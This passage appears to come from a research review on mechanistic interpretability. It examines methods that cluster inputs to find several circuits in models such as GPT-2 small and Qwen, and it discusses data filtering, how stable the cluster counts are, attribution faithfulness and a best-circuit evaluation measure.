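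Any method of grouping inputs can only find groups within the pool it is given. Ordinary text is much broader than 15 templates, but Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%, and Marks and colleagues used a similar filter. Their clusters therefore leave out the model's errors and uncertain predictions, as filtered benchmarks do. Extending the procedure to errors is not straightforward, because a gradient or an attribution score measures effects on a chosen answer, and researchers would have to choose between the correct answer and the model's.

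The number of groups depends on technical choices unrelated to the model, so a finding that a task involves five mechanisms may only reflect those choices. Rai and colleagues applied the gap statistic to the same scores with several clustering algorithms and two ways of compressing the data. They got six, seven or 12 clusters for the mixture of tasks in GPT-2 small, and between three and seven for Qwen's indirect-object sentences, which came in six variants.

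The attribution method matters because a clustering algorithm will find groups even in bad scores. Across the variants that Rai and colleagues tested, every circuit found with EAP-IG had a faithfulness above 0.3 on its own data. With plain edge attribution patching, which is faster, 17 of 59 circuits fell below that level. We would learn little about the model from groups based on those scores. Scores for individual examples are also noisier than averages, so a method that groups examples before averaging has to use the least reliable scores.

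Even a good grouping leaves the question of what to do with a new prompt. As a check that their circuits jointly covered the data, Rai and colleagues scored each test example with whichever circuit worked best on it:

f*(x) = the highest faithfulness of any of the *K* circuits on example *x*.

This measure tends to rise as circuits are added, because each new circuit is another chance of a high score. Rai and colleagues therefore compared it with the same measure for random groups. The measure also selects a circuit only after the results are known. To explain a prompt outside the original pool, researchers would need a rule that assigns it to a cluster beforehand, a problem Rai and colleagues leave open.
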